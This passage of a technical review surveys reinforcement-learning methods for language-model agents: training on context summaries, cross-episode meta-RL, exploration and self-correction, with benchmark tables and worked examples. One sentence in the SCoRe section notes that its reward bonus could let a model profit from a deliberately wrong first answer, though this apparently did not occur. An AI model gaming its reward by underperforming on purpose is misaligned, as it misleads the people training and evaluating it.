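where A is the advantage calculated within that part, N is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later parts, and γλ is a discount factor slightly below 1. They also give every token equal weight, so that a run with many summaries doesn't count for more than a run with few. The larger of their two models solved 66.4% of a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Without the timing correction it solved 63.0%, and without the equal weighting 60.0%.

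### What training on summaries adds

An agent may need to learn both how to write a summary and how to continue from one. Li and colleagues separated these skills by training one version of the agent that worked from its summaries, but with the summary tokens excluded from the update. The table gives success rates in per cent, all tested with compaction on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks.

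| Reinforcement learning | Smaller model, SWE-bench | Smaller model, Terminal-Bench | Larger model, SWE-bench | Larger model, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries untrained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the models to continue from summaries. Training them to write the summaries as well added less than two points, which is within the variation between test runs for the larger model. On Terminal-Bench, training them only to continue from summaries added almost nothing, while training them to write the summaries as well added between four and eight points. Li and colleagues report that their method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter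 model.

Cursor trains its Composer models in much the same way. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) explains that the final reward reinforces all the tokens of a run, including its summaries. Compared with summaries from a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long, the trained summaries halved the error that compaction caused, even though they averaged about 1,000 tokens and the prompted ones more than 5,000. Cursor used its own benchmark and prompt for the comparison, so the result still needs independent confirmation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the training recipe of Composer 2.

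In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, summaries grew longer during training. The reward may explain the difference, since Composer 2's reward penalizes longer runs. Neither result suggests a single best length.

In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI describes the model as its first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and reports internal runs of more than 24 hours. OpenAI does not explain how the training works or whether the training rewards the summaries. The model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, but it also ran at a higher reasoning effort, so the gain can't be attributed to compaction.

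### Rewriting, selecting and reconstructing

Some methods compact far more often. In Zhou, Qu and colleagues' *MEM1* (2025), the agent answers several questions by searching a text collection. After every turn, it combines its previous notes, its last query and the result into new notes, and the software deletes the older text. The agent can earn the reward only if the new notes contain the information the answers require.

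Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 questions at once. With 16, it answered an average of 1.97 correctly. An untrained model of the same size with the same deletion rule averaged 0.40, and a model twice the size that kept its full history averaged 0.57. The trained model used at most about 1,000 tokens of context, roughly a quarter of what the larger model used.

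The absolute score is low, partly because the limit of 20 turns left little more than one search per question. It barely exceeds the 1.87 correct answers the agent gave when it had only eight questions. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because training also taught the agent to search better.

*ReSum* (2025) uses a separate model to write summaries. Li and colleagues point out that its training improves the agent's use of summaries but leaves the summariser unchanged. In SUPO, another method from 2025, the agent writes its own summaries and learns to do so jointly with tool use, according to *ContextPilot* (2026). When Li and colleagues reimplemented SUPO, it scored two points higher than the untrained larger model on SWE-bench and no higher on Terminal-Bench. They attribute their own method's better results to a critic that estimates an advantage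 for each token, whereas SUPO applies the same advantage to every part of a run.

An agent can also keep selected parts of its history. In *ECHO* (2026), the agent keeps its latest three turns and selects up to eight memories of earlier turns, each linked to the turn it came from. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), ECHO then credits the turns that the agent selected in successful runs. This is a more precise signal than one score for a whole summary.

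*SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the old history and uses a second model, whose weights stay fixed, to fill them in from the summary and the remaining context. The summariser's reward depends on how well this works, minus a penalty for length, and doesn't use task success. This gives more frequent feedback than waiting for the end of a task, but it rewards whatever helps to reconstruct the history, which may not be what determines the best next action.

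### A summary that prevents a later correction

A summary can be accurate when written and still mislead the agent later. Suppose that the agent repairing the date library first tries method A, which reads the date order from the computer's regional settings. It fails because the sandbox lacks the European language data. The context window then fills up, and the summary reads, "Method A fails. Write a custom parser instead." Forty turns later, the agent installs the European language data because another test needs it. Method A might now work, but the agent may not retry it because the summary omits why it failed.

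With the full transcript, the agent can connect the installation with the earlier error. Suppose it initially gave method A an 80% chance of being a sound repair. Without the language data, the method was certain to fail whether or not it was sound, so the failure was no evidence against it and the probability is still 80%.

An agent that has only the summary must guess what the failure meant. If it assumes that a sound method fails in one attempt out of ten and an unsound one always fails, it calculates

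P(sound | failure) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

If the custom parser has a 50% chance of success and the agent has time to finish only one method, it will choose the parser. The agent's chance of success is then 50% instead of 80%. It could discover the mistake only by trying method A again, which the summary discourages. If the summary had added "because the European language data is missing", the agent could have corrected the mistake.

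In the Bayesian account, the short summary is not a sufficient statistic. A running count was sufficient for the two-armed bandit because every pull took place under the same conditions. But a coding agent changes the conditions as it works, so it can learn little from a result without knowing the conditions that produced it.

The extra clause is worth 0.3 here, so outcome reward can teach an agent to record conditions. But if such cases are uncommon, a length penalty could cancel the incentive, as with other rare hidden variables.

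Li and colleagues found similar failures in real summaries. Some recorded that tests had failed but kept a wrong diagnosis. In one case, a model trained without compaction listed an old database failure as current although a later test had succeeded, and the agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed. They also had a language model rate summaries from 79 tasks from 0 to 5. Compared with training without compaction, their method raised the score for preserving the task's requirements from 3.67 to 4.00, but the score for preserving failures and their diagnoses only from 3.38 to 3.48. The method seems to have helped least with the information an agent needs to correct its mistakes later.

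The format of the memory can help. AgentFold, which *ACM* describes, replaces a stretch of turns with a record of what the agent explored, what it concluded and what remains open. Files offer another safeguard, because a short summary can include the path to a file that contains the full error message. For example, during a 170-turn run on a difficult programming task, Composer compressed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000 that listed the paths of six files it was using. The summary also included causes for several failures and a warning that a memory setting chosen earlier might be too small.

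### Using the environment as memory

Conjecture cites an experiment in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that a network without internal memory can use its environment instead. The agent looked at a simulated screen and could only move its gaze. Two flashes appeared about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds apart. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target.

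A recurrent network learned this task almost perfectly. Its hidden state worked as a timer that counted up between the flashes and down afterwards. A second network, which saw only the current image and carried nothing over between steps, also learned the task. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking showed how much time had passed. At the second flash, it switched to another path, which was longer if the interval had been longer.

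The network with this memory learned more slowly than the recurrent network, timed intervals less accurately and handled intervals that were not in its training less well. Its performance also collapsed when the researchers calculated updates from chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, while the recurrent network's did not. This is probably because the recurrent network could still trace an error back through its hidden state over all 100 steps. The other network had to learn from reward alone that an eye movement now would be useful later.

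Language-model agents face the same difficulty with notes. Writing a file brings no immediate benefit, and the reward reinforces it only if training connects the note with a success that may come hundreds of turns later. The experiment shows that this kind of memory is possible, but not that it supports much learning, since the gaze had to store only one number for a second or two. A file can store far more, and the model has already seen many written notes in pretraining.

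In a control experiment, Deverett and colleagues replaced the trained recurrent layer with a random one whose weights never changed, and the agent learned equally well. It didn't have to learn what to store, because the random layer already preserved the elapsed time in some form. A full transcript also preserves everything without training, so the agent only has to learn to read it.

### Is a long window used or merely available?

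Current models have trouble reading long inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes three abilities. *Recall* means finding a fact that the text states. *State tracking* means working out the result of many changes, such as the final contents of a file after a series of edits. *Pattern learning* means inferring a tendency from many observations, such as how a particular person plays rock-paper-scissors.

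Pattern learning is closest to inner learning, because each test has its own hidden variable and more observations should make the answer more certain. The strongest commercial models had almost perfect recall at 512,000 tokens, but many barely beat simple baselines at pattern learning. Scores sometimes rose and then fell as inputs grew, even though the longer inputs contained more evidence. On some tasks, models lost up to 80% of their performance between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

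For example, a model had to predict market movements from a long list of examples. It noticed that the answer matched the last number in two of them, adopted this as its rule and ignored the other examples in its context, which included evidence against the rule.

Yen and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length often did worse than the pretrained models they came from. Some ran out of tokens before answering, but raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought no further improvement. The comparison includes all training after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it is evidence against the assumption that such training automatically improves learning from long experience.

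These tests probably understate what agents can do. The models had to track states without running code, whereas a coding agent can open a file to check its current contents. The models also received all their observations at once and could not choose what to test next.

Length does not matter as much in every test. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about networks of connected facts, increased the context from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% throughout. Its score was already low at the shortest length, which suggests that reasoning was a greater obstacle for it than the amount of text. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance or a real decline that the test was too small to confirm.

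### Is memory a binding limit?

Storage space can limit an agent that cannot compact its context. Li and colleagues' larger model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks when it had to stop at the end of one 80,000-token window. Allowing one compaction raised this to 65.3%, and allowing up to three raised it to 66.4%, so space alone was no longer much of a constraint after the first compaction.

A larger window was not clearly better. The same base model solved 64.0% when trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. The comparison somewhat favours compaction, because four windows of 80,000 tokens allow twice as much text in total. The skill also depended on the format, as the model trained with compaction solved only 61.8% when given the long window instead.

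The content of the summaries mattered about as much as the space. When Li and colleagues kept the smaller model as the agent and changed only which model wrote its summaries, success ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. For a single attempt at a typical coding task, then, inner learning today is probably limited less by memory capacity than by what the agent chooses to keep and how well it learns from a long record.

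None of these experiments measured the gain from experience, G_k. Compaction may raise success only because it gives the agent more time to work. To separate this effect from learning, researchers could delete only the results of failed attempts from each summary and keep the list of edited files and remaining tasks. A large drop in success would show that the agent had been using what it learned from its failures.

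## One attempt per task versus several attempts in a row

An agent gains little from a discovery it makes late in an attempt if the attempt then ends and the agent loses its memory. In agentic reinforcement learning, this usually happens after every rollout. Duan and colleagues' networks instead kept their memory and collected reward over a whole trial of several attempts.

### A plan that pays off on the second attempt

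Suppose a coding agent has a limited number of turns to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project. If it immediately edits the file most likely to contain the bug, it succeeds 50% of the time. If it instead spends most of its turns learning how the project works, it has few left for the fix and succeeds only 20% of the time. But if it could then start the same task again with its notes, it would succeed 95% of the time.

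| Plan | First attempt | Second attempt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Single-episode training uses only the score from the first attempt. In a GRPO group with equal numbers of safe and exploratory rollouts, the mean score is 0.35. The safe rollouts get an average advantage of +0.15 and the exploratory ones −0.15, so exploration becomes less frequent. If training instead uses the sum of the scores from both attempts, the mean is 1.075. The safe rollouts then get an average advantage of −0.075 and the exploratory ones +0.075, so exploration becomes more frequent.

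The developers may also give later attempts less weight. With a discount γ on the second attempt, the two plans are equally good when

0.5 + 0.5γ = 0.2 + 0.95γ,

which gives γ = 0.3/0.45 ≈ 0.67. Exploring is better above this value, and the safe plan is better below it.

Running more rollouts of each task does not solve the problem, because each independent rollout is still a first attempt. If the model learns how the project works in one rollout, it can't use that knowledge in the others. The training update may store the knowledge in the weights, but that helps only if the same project comes up again.

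Training across episodes can lead an agent to explore more widely in the first one. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent, not a language model, that learned to search mazes over a series of episodes. As training progressed, the agent covered more area in the first episode.

### The cross-episode return

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models with a method called LaMer. A trial consists of up to three episodes that start from the same state. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next prompt contains the earlier transcripts and reflections.

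The return for an action at step t of episode n, with episodes numbered from 0 to N − 1, is

G_t^(n) = g_t^(n) + Σ_{m=n+1}^{N−1} γ_traj^(m−n) · g_0^(m).

Here g_t^(n) is the reward from that action to the end of its episode, g_0^(m) is the reward of a whole later episode, and γ_traj is the cross-episode discount. (Rewards within an episode have a separate discount, which the example ignores.) In the example, the first actions of the exploratory plan have an expected return of 0.2 + 0.95γ_traj, compared with 0.2 under single-episode training. Training also rewards the reflection for the success of the next episode.

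LaMer ends a trial at the first success, so the second attempt counts only if the first one fails. If the safe plan's attempts are independent, its return is 0.5 + γ_traj · 0.5 · 0.5. If the exploratory plan yields its information even when the first attempt fails, its return is 0.2 + γ_traj · 0.8 · 0.95. The two returns are equal at γ_traj = 0.3/0.51 ≈ 0.59. At LaMer's default of 0.6, the plans would be almost tied, with returns of 0.650 for the safe plan and 0.656 for the exploratory plan.

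But the safe plan may fail because of a hidden fact about the project, and then repeating it will fail again. A second attempt then adds nothing, so exploring is better for any discount above 0.3/0.76 ≈ 0.39. The incentive to explore is therefore strongest when a fixed plan would fail the same way each time. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the best discount also varied, from around 0.6 on two tasks to 0.9 on MineSweeper, where the player has to locate the mines.

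### Results with LaMer

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck. In MineSweeper, it uncovers cells on a small board with three hidden mines and loses if it hits one. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, it must buy a product that fits a description.

The strongest comparison model was trained with the same algorithm as LaMer, GiGPO (a relative of GRPO), but on independent episodes. Both models used 24 episodes per update, which LaMer grouped into eight trials of three. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another.

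The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single episodes | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single episodes | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Single episodes | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

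After three attempts, LaMer led by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On MineSweeper and Webshop its first attempts were worse, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early reward for information. This sacrifice is not inevitable, since LaMer was also better on the first attempt when Jiang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the base model for Sokoban and MineSweeper.

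The comparison in the table favours LaMer because the single-episode model had no memory of its earlier attempts. When given the same transcripts and reflections as LaMer, the single-episode model reached 47.9% on Sokoban, 60.4% on MineSweeper and 74.0% on Webshop after three attempts. LaMer still led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points. Memory alone helped the single-episode model a little on two tasks and not at all on the third.

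Success within three attempts can also rise without any learning, because an agent that varies its moves at random will sometimes succeed by luck where one that repeats the same moves would keep failing. LaMer's agents varied their behavior more than those from single-episode training. On the second attempt, LaMer solved 40% of the MineSweeper boards it had lost at first, compared with 6% for the single-episode model without memory. Erasing LaMer's memory between attempts would show how much of the 40% comes from learning.

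Jiang and colleagues instead trained versions with different kinds of memory:

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The agents probably used what they had written in memory. Its content made a difference of about 22 points on Sokoban and 11 on MineSweeper, whereas it should hardly have mattered if random variation explained the improvement. On Webshop, the difference was only 3.5 points.

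The agents learned different things in each game. In MineSweeper, the mines are hidden but stay in the same places on the next attempt, so the agent can use what it found out about their locations. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, and a failed attempt shows the agent that a plan leaves a box stuck, which it could have worked out in advance with more thought. Jiang and colleagues had switched off the model's extended reasoning, so the extra attempts may have partly made up for its absence.

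LaMer also outperformed the single-episode model on new kinds of task in the household simulator ALFWorld. The models trained on four types of chore, including cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere. On cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and the single-episode model 58.1%. On placing two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. These chores share most of their steps with the training tasks, so the result is evidence of transfer to closely related tasks, but it doesn't show that LaMer can learn in an unfamiliar world.

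### Transfer to new games

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, set a harder test with their method ORBIT. They trained models on five games (Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a simplified Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden tendencies) and then tested them on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

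ORBIT has three episodes per trial and keeps the full transcript, with no separate reflection step. The reward is the undiscounted number of successful episodes, so the two plans in the example would be worth 1.0 and 1.15. The system prompt includes a notice that the task will repeat and an instruction to use what was learned earlier, so the model does not have to discover that earlier attempts are relevant.

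The success rates of Qwen3-8B in the third episode were:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

On the maze, single-episode training alone produced about 70% of ORBIT's improvement over the base model. On Mastermind, it made the model slightly worse, while ORBIT more than doubled the success rate.

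Success in Mastermind depends heavily on remembering earlier episodes. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible codes, and the player has three guesses per episode. A wrong guess can receive one of eight answers. A player who starts with no information can therefore find at most 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 of the 120 codes, or 61%, in three guesses. Feedback from earlier episodes removes this limit, because the player has nine guesses in total.

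ORBIT's 0.59 is just below the 61%, so this alone does not prove that the model used its earlier guesses. Better evidence is that its success rose from one episode to the next, whereas the single-episode model soon stopped improving or got worse.

Lin and colleagues also measured exploration by counting the new states an agent reached after failing. In the second episode, the base model reached 1.64 new states on average, the single-episode model 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. Single-episode training accounted for about four-fifths of ORBIT's gain over the base model. In the third episode, after two failures, the counts for the same three models were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48. Single-episode training evidently taught the model much of the habit of trying something different, perhaps because it also made the model better at moving through a maze.

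Lin and colleagues do not say whether both methods used the same number of training episodes, so ORBIT may have had more training. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2. But they selected the checkpoint with the best third-episode success on the test games, which makes the result look better than it would on new games.

### Which attempts should count

An agent has more freedom to explore if its first attempts do not affect the final score. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward each episode for its improvement over the previous one. Without a discount, the rewards for three episodes add up to

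R_1 + (R_2 − R_1) + (R_3 − R_2) = R_3,

so only the last episode counts. With a cross-episode discount γ, the first of two attempts has the return R_1 + γ(R_2 − R_1). In the example, exploring is then better whenever γ is above 0.4. MAGE uses 0.6, which gives 0.65 for exploring and 0.5 for the safe plan.

MAGE also trains models against game opponents with different fixed styles. The model isn't told which opponent it faces, so the style is a hidden task variable. In noughts and crosses, the model trained with MAGE won 67.2% of the time by the final episode, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for single-episode GiGPO.

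The same experiments cast some doubt on LaMer's results. When Yang and colleagues trained LaMer themselves, it scored lower than single-episode GiGPO on both Sokoban (68.8% versus 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% versus 79.7%). Jiang and colleagues had found large advantages for LaMer on both tasks. The base model was the same, but Yang and colleagues allowed it to reason at length, so this was not an exact replication. MAGE reached 77.3% on Sokoban and 100% on Webshop. The benefit of several attempts seems to depend strongly on how reward is assigned to them and on other training details.

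*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) brings the approach closer to everyday agentic work. Its method, MR-Search, trains a model to answer a question by searching Wikipedia, reflect on its answer, and search and answer again. Training scores every answer, but the model never sees whether an answer was right, so it must judge from the evidence whether to revise.

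With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search answered 46.0% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for the single-answer method Search-R1. MR-Search fell to 43.8% when Xiao and colleagues stopped crediting earlier answers with the success of later ones, so almost all of its lead depended on that credit. Practice in reflecting and answering again added little without it. Letting Search-R1 reflect and search again at test time brought only marginal gains.

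They also tried giving no reward for the early answers, which let the model use them purely to explore but removed the feedback on them. This raised success from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a collection of questions that need longer searches, but lowered it on the other seven benchmarks.

### A long episode may already be a trial

The main objection to the reset argument is that one agentic episode often contains many attempts. A coding agent may edit a file, see a test fail, undo the edit and try something else, perhaps twenty times before it submits. Its context carries over from each attempt to the next. The outcome reward depends only on the final code, so early failures don't lower it unless the agent runs out of turns or the reward also penalises length.

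This is close to MAGE's reward, in which only the last attempt counts. Suppose both attempts in the example fit into one long episode. If the agent can recognise a success and keep it, the safe plan succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 and the exploratory plan with probability 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.96. If it can't and always submits the second attempt, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95. Exploring is better in both cases, even though training never goes beyond a single episode.

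*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this view. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B before and after ordinary single-episode training. They put both versions in the same situations partway through a task and scored their next actions, first across all situations and then only after an error they had inserted. The first two rows of the table show how often the trained model chose the better action. The other two show how often each version went on to complete the task after an inserted error.

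| | FrozenLake (a grid game with holes) | DeepCoder-MT (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Trained model's success after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Base model's success after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |

The trained model did no better than the base model on the average step, but much better after something had gone wrong. Its advantage also grew later in an episode, and it shrank or reversed when Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns. On the programming task, the average quality of single steps fell during training while success on whole tasks rose. The exploratory plan also starts weaker but leads to better results if there is enough time.

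Even so, the model may only have learned better fixed routines for repairing errors. The experiment had no condition without feedback, so it is unknown how much the model gains from experience. The weaker early steps could reflect deliberate testing, or less care about mistakes that the agent can still correct.

ORBIT's results suggest the opposite. Its single-episode model had also trained on Wordle, where a player has up to ten guesses and must use the feedback from each, so it had practiced trial and error within an episode. Yet on Mastermind, which gives similar feedback, the model did not learn to combine guesses from different episodes. The format may have been the problem, because the model had never trained on a transcript that continued after a game ended.

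### Which tasks allow a second try

Whether a long episode can replace several attempts depends on what happens after a mistake:

| Task | Can the agent try again within one episode? | What another attempt could add |
|---|---|---|
| Coding in a sandbox | Yes, it can undo edits and rerun tests | The result of the hidden tests, if the agent sees it |
| Web search | Yes, but it rarely learns that an answer is wrong | A chance to reconsider a complete answer |
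| Simulated office services | Usually, but not after sending an email or making a payment | A second chance after an irreversible action |
| Sokoban | Only if no box is stuck | A fresh board and a warning about the failed plan |
| MineSweeper | No, the first mine ends the game | The position of that mine |

The objection applies most to coding in a sandbox, provided that the tests are informative and the agent has enough turns. It applies least to MineSweeper, because an episode of the game cannot contain a failure and a second try. LaMer's large gain on MineSweeper is therefore weak evidence that coding agents need several formal attempts.

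Training with several attempts per task could still teach a coding agent to write stricter tests of its own after it sees its code fail the hidden tests. Single-episode training gives it no chance to practise this, however long the episode.

A long episode also ends when the task does, so an agent that has worked out a project's unwritten conventions loses them before its next task in the same project, even if its notes could have saved time. *Connect the Dots* (2026) instead trains models on sequences of tasks. Between tasks, the model updates a short text of hints for itself, and each episode's return is the average of its own reward and those of the later tasks. In *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), the tasks in a sequence differ but share a hidden regularity. In one game, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793. Binary search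 is sensible at first, but a model that notices the pattern can later succeed in one or two guesses. Reinforcement learning over whole sequences improved adaptation, and the gains carried over to environments not used in training.

### What a fair comparison would need

In both LaMer and ORBIT, the comparison model trained on one short attempt at a time. Testing the objection requires a comparison with a model trained on single episodes long enough for many tries. Researchers should compare training on three episodes of 20 turns with training on one episode of 60, using the same base model, tasks and total number of training turns. They should then test both models in both formats, so that neither has an advantage merely because it trained on the test format.

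Both models would also need the same instructions and the same memory. The results should include the success rate of each attempt as well as the rate of success within three attempts, because the latter can't fall as attempts are added and can rise through random variation alone. Comparing each agent with a version whose memory is erased before each new attempt would show how much the agent gains from what it remembers.

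An agent may do better on later attempts because it collected better information or because it made better use of it. Mittal and colleagues separate these by having one agent take over from another. Agent A plays the first K tasks in a sequence of N, and agent B continues from A's full history. The score is the total reward on the remaining tasks,

R_tail(A → B) = Σ_{i=K+1}^{N} r_i.

Changing A while keeping B the same measures how well A explores, and changing B while keeping A the same measures how well B uses the information it gets from A. Using this method to compare models trained on long episodes with models trained on several short ones could show whether long episodes teach an agent to collect information, to use it, or both.

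It is unclear how much the developers of leading models already train across attempts. Golubev and colleagues and Luo and colleagues describe training procedures for coding that use independent rollouts. Research on training across attempts mostly uses models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues leave its use in large agentic training runs to future work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, covers LaMer and ORBIT in a section on "other" frameworks. This suggests that training across attempts is not yet a standard part of published methods, but it is weak evidence of what companies do internally.

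## Training language models to explore and to correct themselves

Training across several attempts rewards inner learning as a whole. Other researchers have separately trained models in two of its components, correcting their own mistakes and exploring before settling on an answer. Such training can raise scores in different ways. A model may learn a better fixed strategy, such as a more reliable method for solving equations. It may learn a habit of retrying that responds to every failure in the same way. Or it may learn a procedure whose next step depends on all the evidence so far, which is inner learning in the strong sense.

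### Regret

*Regret* is the reward a player loses by not choosing the best option every time. For a bandit it is

Regret_T = Σ_{t=1}^{T} (μ* − μ_{a_t}),

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ_{a_t} that of the arm pulled at step t. Take the earlier bandit, with payout probabilities of 0.8 for arm A and 0.2 for arm B, and a player who pulls B, A, A, B, A. Each pull of B costs 0.6, so the regret is 1.2. The actual payouts don't enter the sum, so luck with B would not lower it.

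For three ways of playing this bandit, the expected regret is:

| Rule | 10 pulls | 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same arm, picked at random | 3.0 | 30 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 1.4 | 12.2 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Always pulling the same arm is a fixed strategy, and switching after every loss resembles a habit of retrying. Regret keeps growing at a constant rate under both. The Bayes-optimal player's regret almost stops growing because the player soon identifies the better arm. After ten pulls, the switching rule's regret is only 0.6 higher than the Bayes-optimal player's, so a short test can make a simple habit look nearly as good as learning.

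### Learning to correct an answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had models answer a problem, then try again after being told only that there might be an error. Gemini 1.5 Flash's second answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, were less accurate than its first because it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

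The researchers first tried imitation. They collected cases in which the model had corrected itself and fine-tuned it on those. In another version, they paired wrong answers with right ones to create artificial corrections. The table compares the results with those of their own method, SCoRe, in per cent of all problems:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
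|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating artificial corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the old model's mistakes, while the fine-tuned model made different ones. As training on artificial corrections continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own. Second, imitation taught the model not to change its answers, most clearly in the fourth row, where the second answer never changed the result.

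Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers removes the mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning still failed to teach correction. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model that gives its best answer first and then repeats it can earn as much reward on the training problems as one that corrects itself, so training gives it no incentive to adapt.

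SCoRe creates this incentive in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from the base model's. The first answers therefore keep their usual mistakes, and the model can raise its reward only by correcting them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second,

bonus = α · (r_2 − r_1),

where r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, the second answer earns 3 if it repairs a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it stays wrong and −2 if it spoils a right answer. Added over both answers, a repair earns 3 and two right answers earn only 2, so a model could in principle profit from a deliberately wrong first answer. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first answers also became more accurate.

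Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. The model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first before training, and 4.4 points more accurate afterward. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Corrections mattered more in coding. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained on one set of short programming problems and tested on another, HumanEval, scored 52.4% on its first answers and 64.6% on its second. It corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of all problems, compared with 7.9% before training.

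The second answer also takes extra computation. A version trained on single answers solved 61.8% of the MATH problems on the first try, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after two. But correction seems to be a good use of extra computation. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while correcting 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5.

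SCoRe taught the model to revise its answers selectively. On MATH, the trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made about 2% of its right ones wrong, whereas blind retrying would change right and wrong answers alike. But the model received no new information between answers, so the improvement came from further thought rather than from experience of the task. The model was trained for only one round of correction and tested only on mathematics and short programs.

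Search experiments by Xiao and colleagues (2026) support the conclusion that practice in answering twice isn't enough without the right reward. Agents may need less specialized training when the environment reports their errors, since agents in a study by Zhu and colleagues (2026) learned to recover from mistakes through ordinary training.

### Exploring within one long answer

Reasoning models often make several attempts at a problem before answering. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided this reasoning into episodes, starting a new one wherever the model wrote a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". They then cut the reasoning off after different numbers of episodes and made the model answer immediately.

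One test used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In responses with more than 40 stretches of reasoning, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several quick answers worked better. The model kept retrying, but its later attempts often brought it no closer to the solution.

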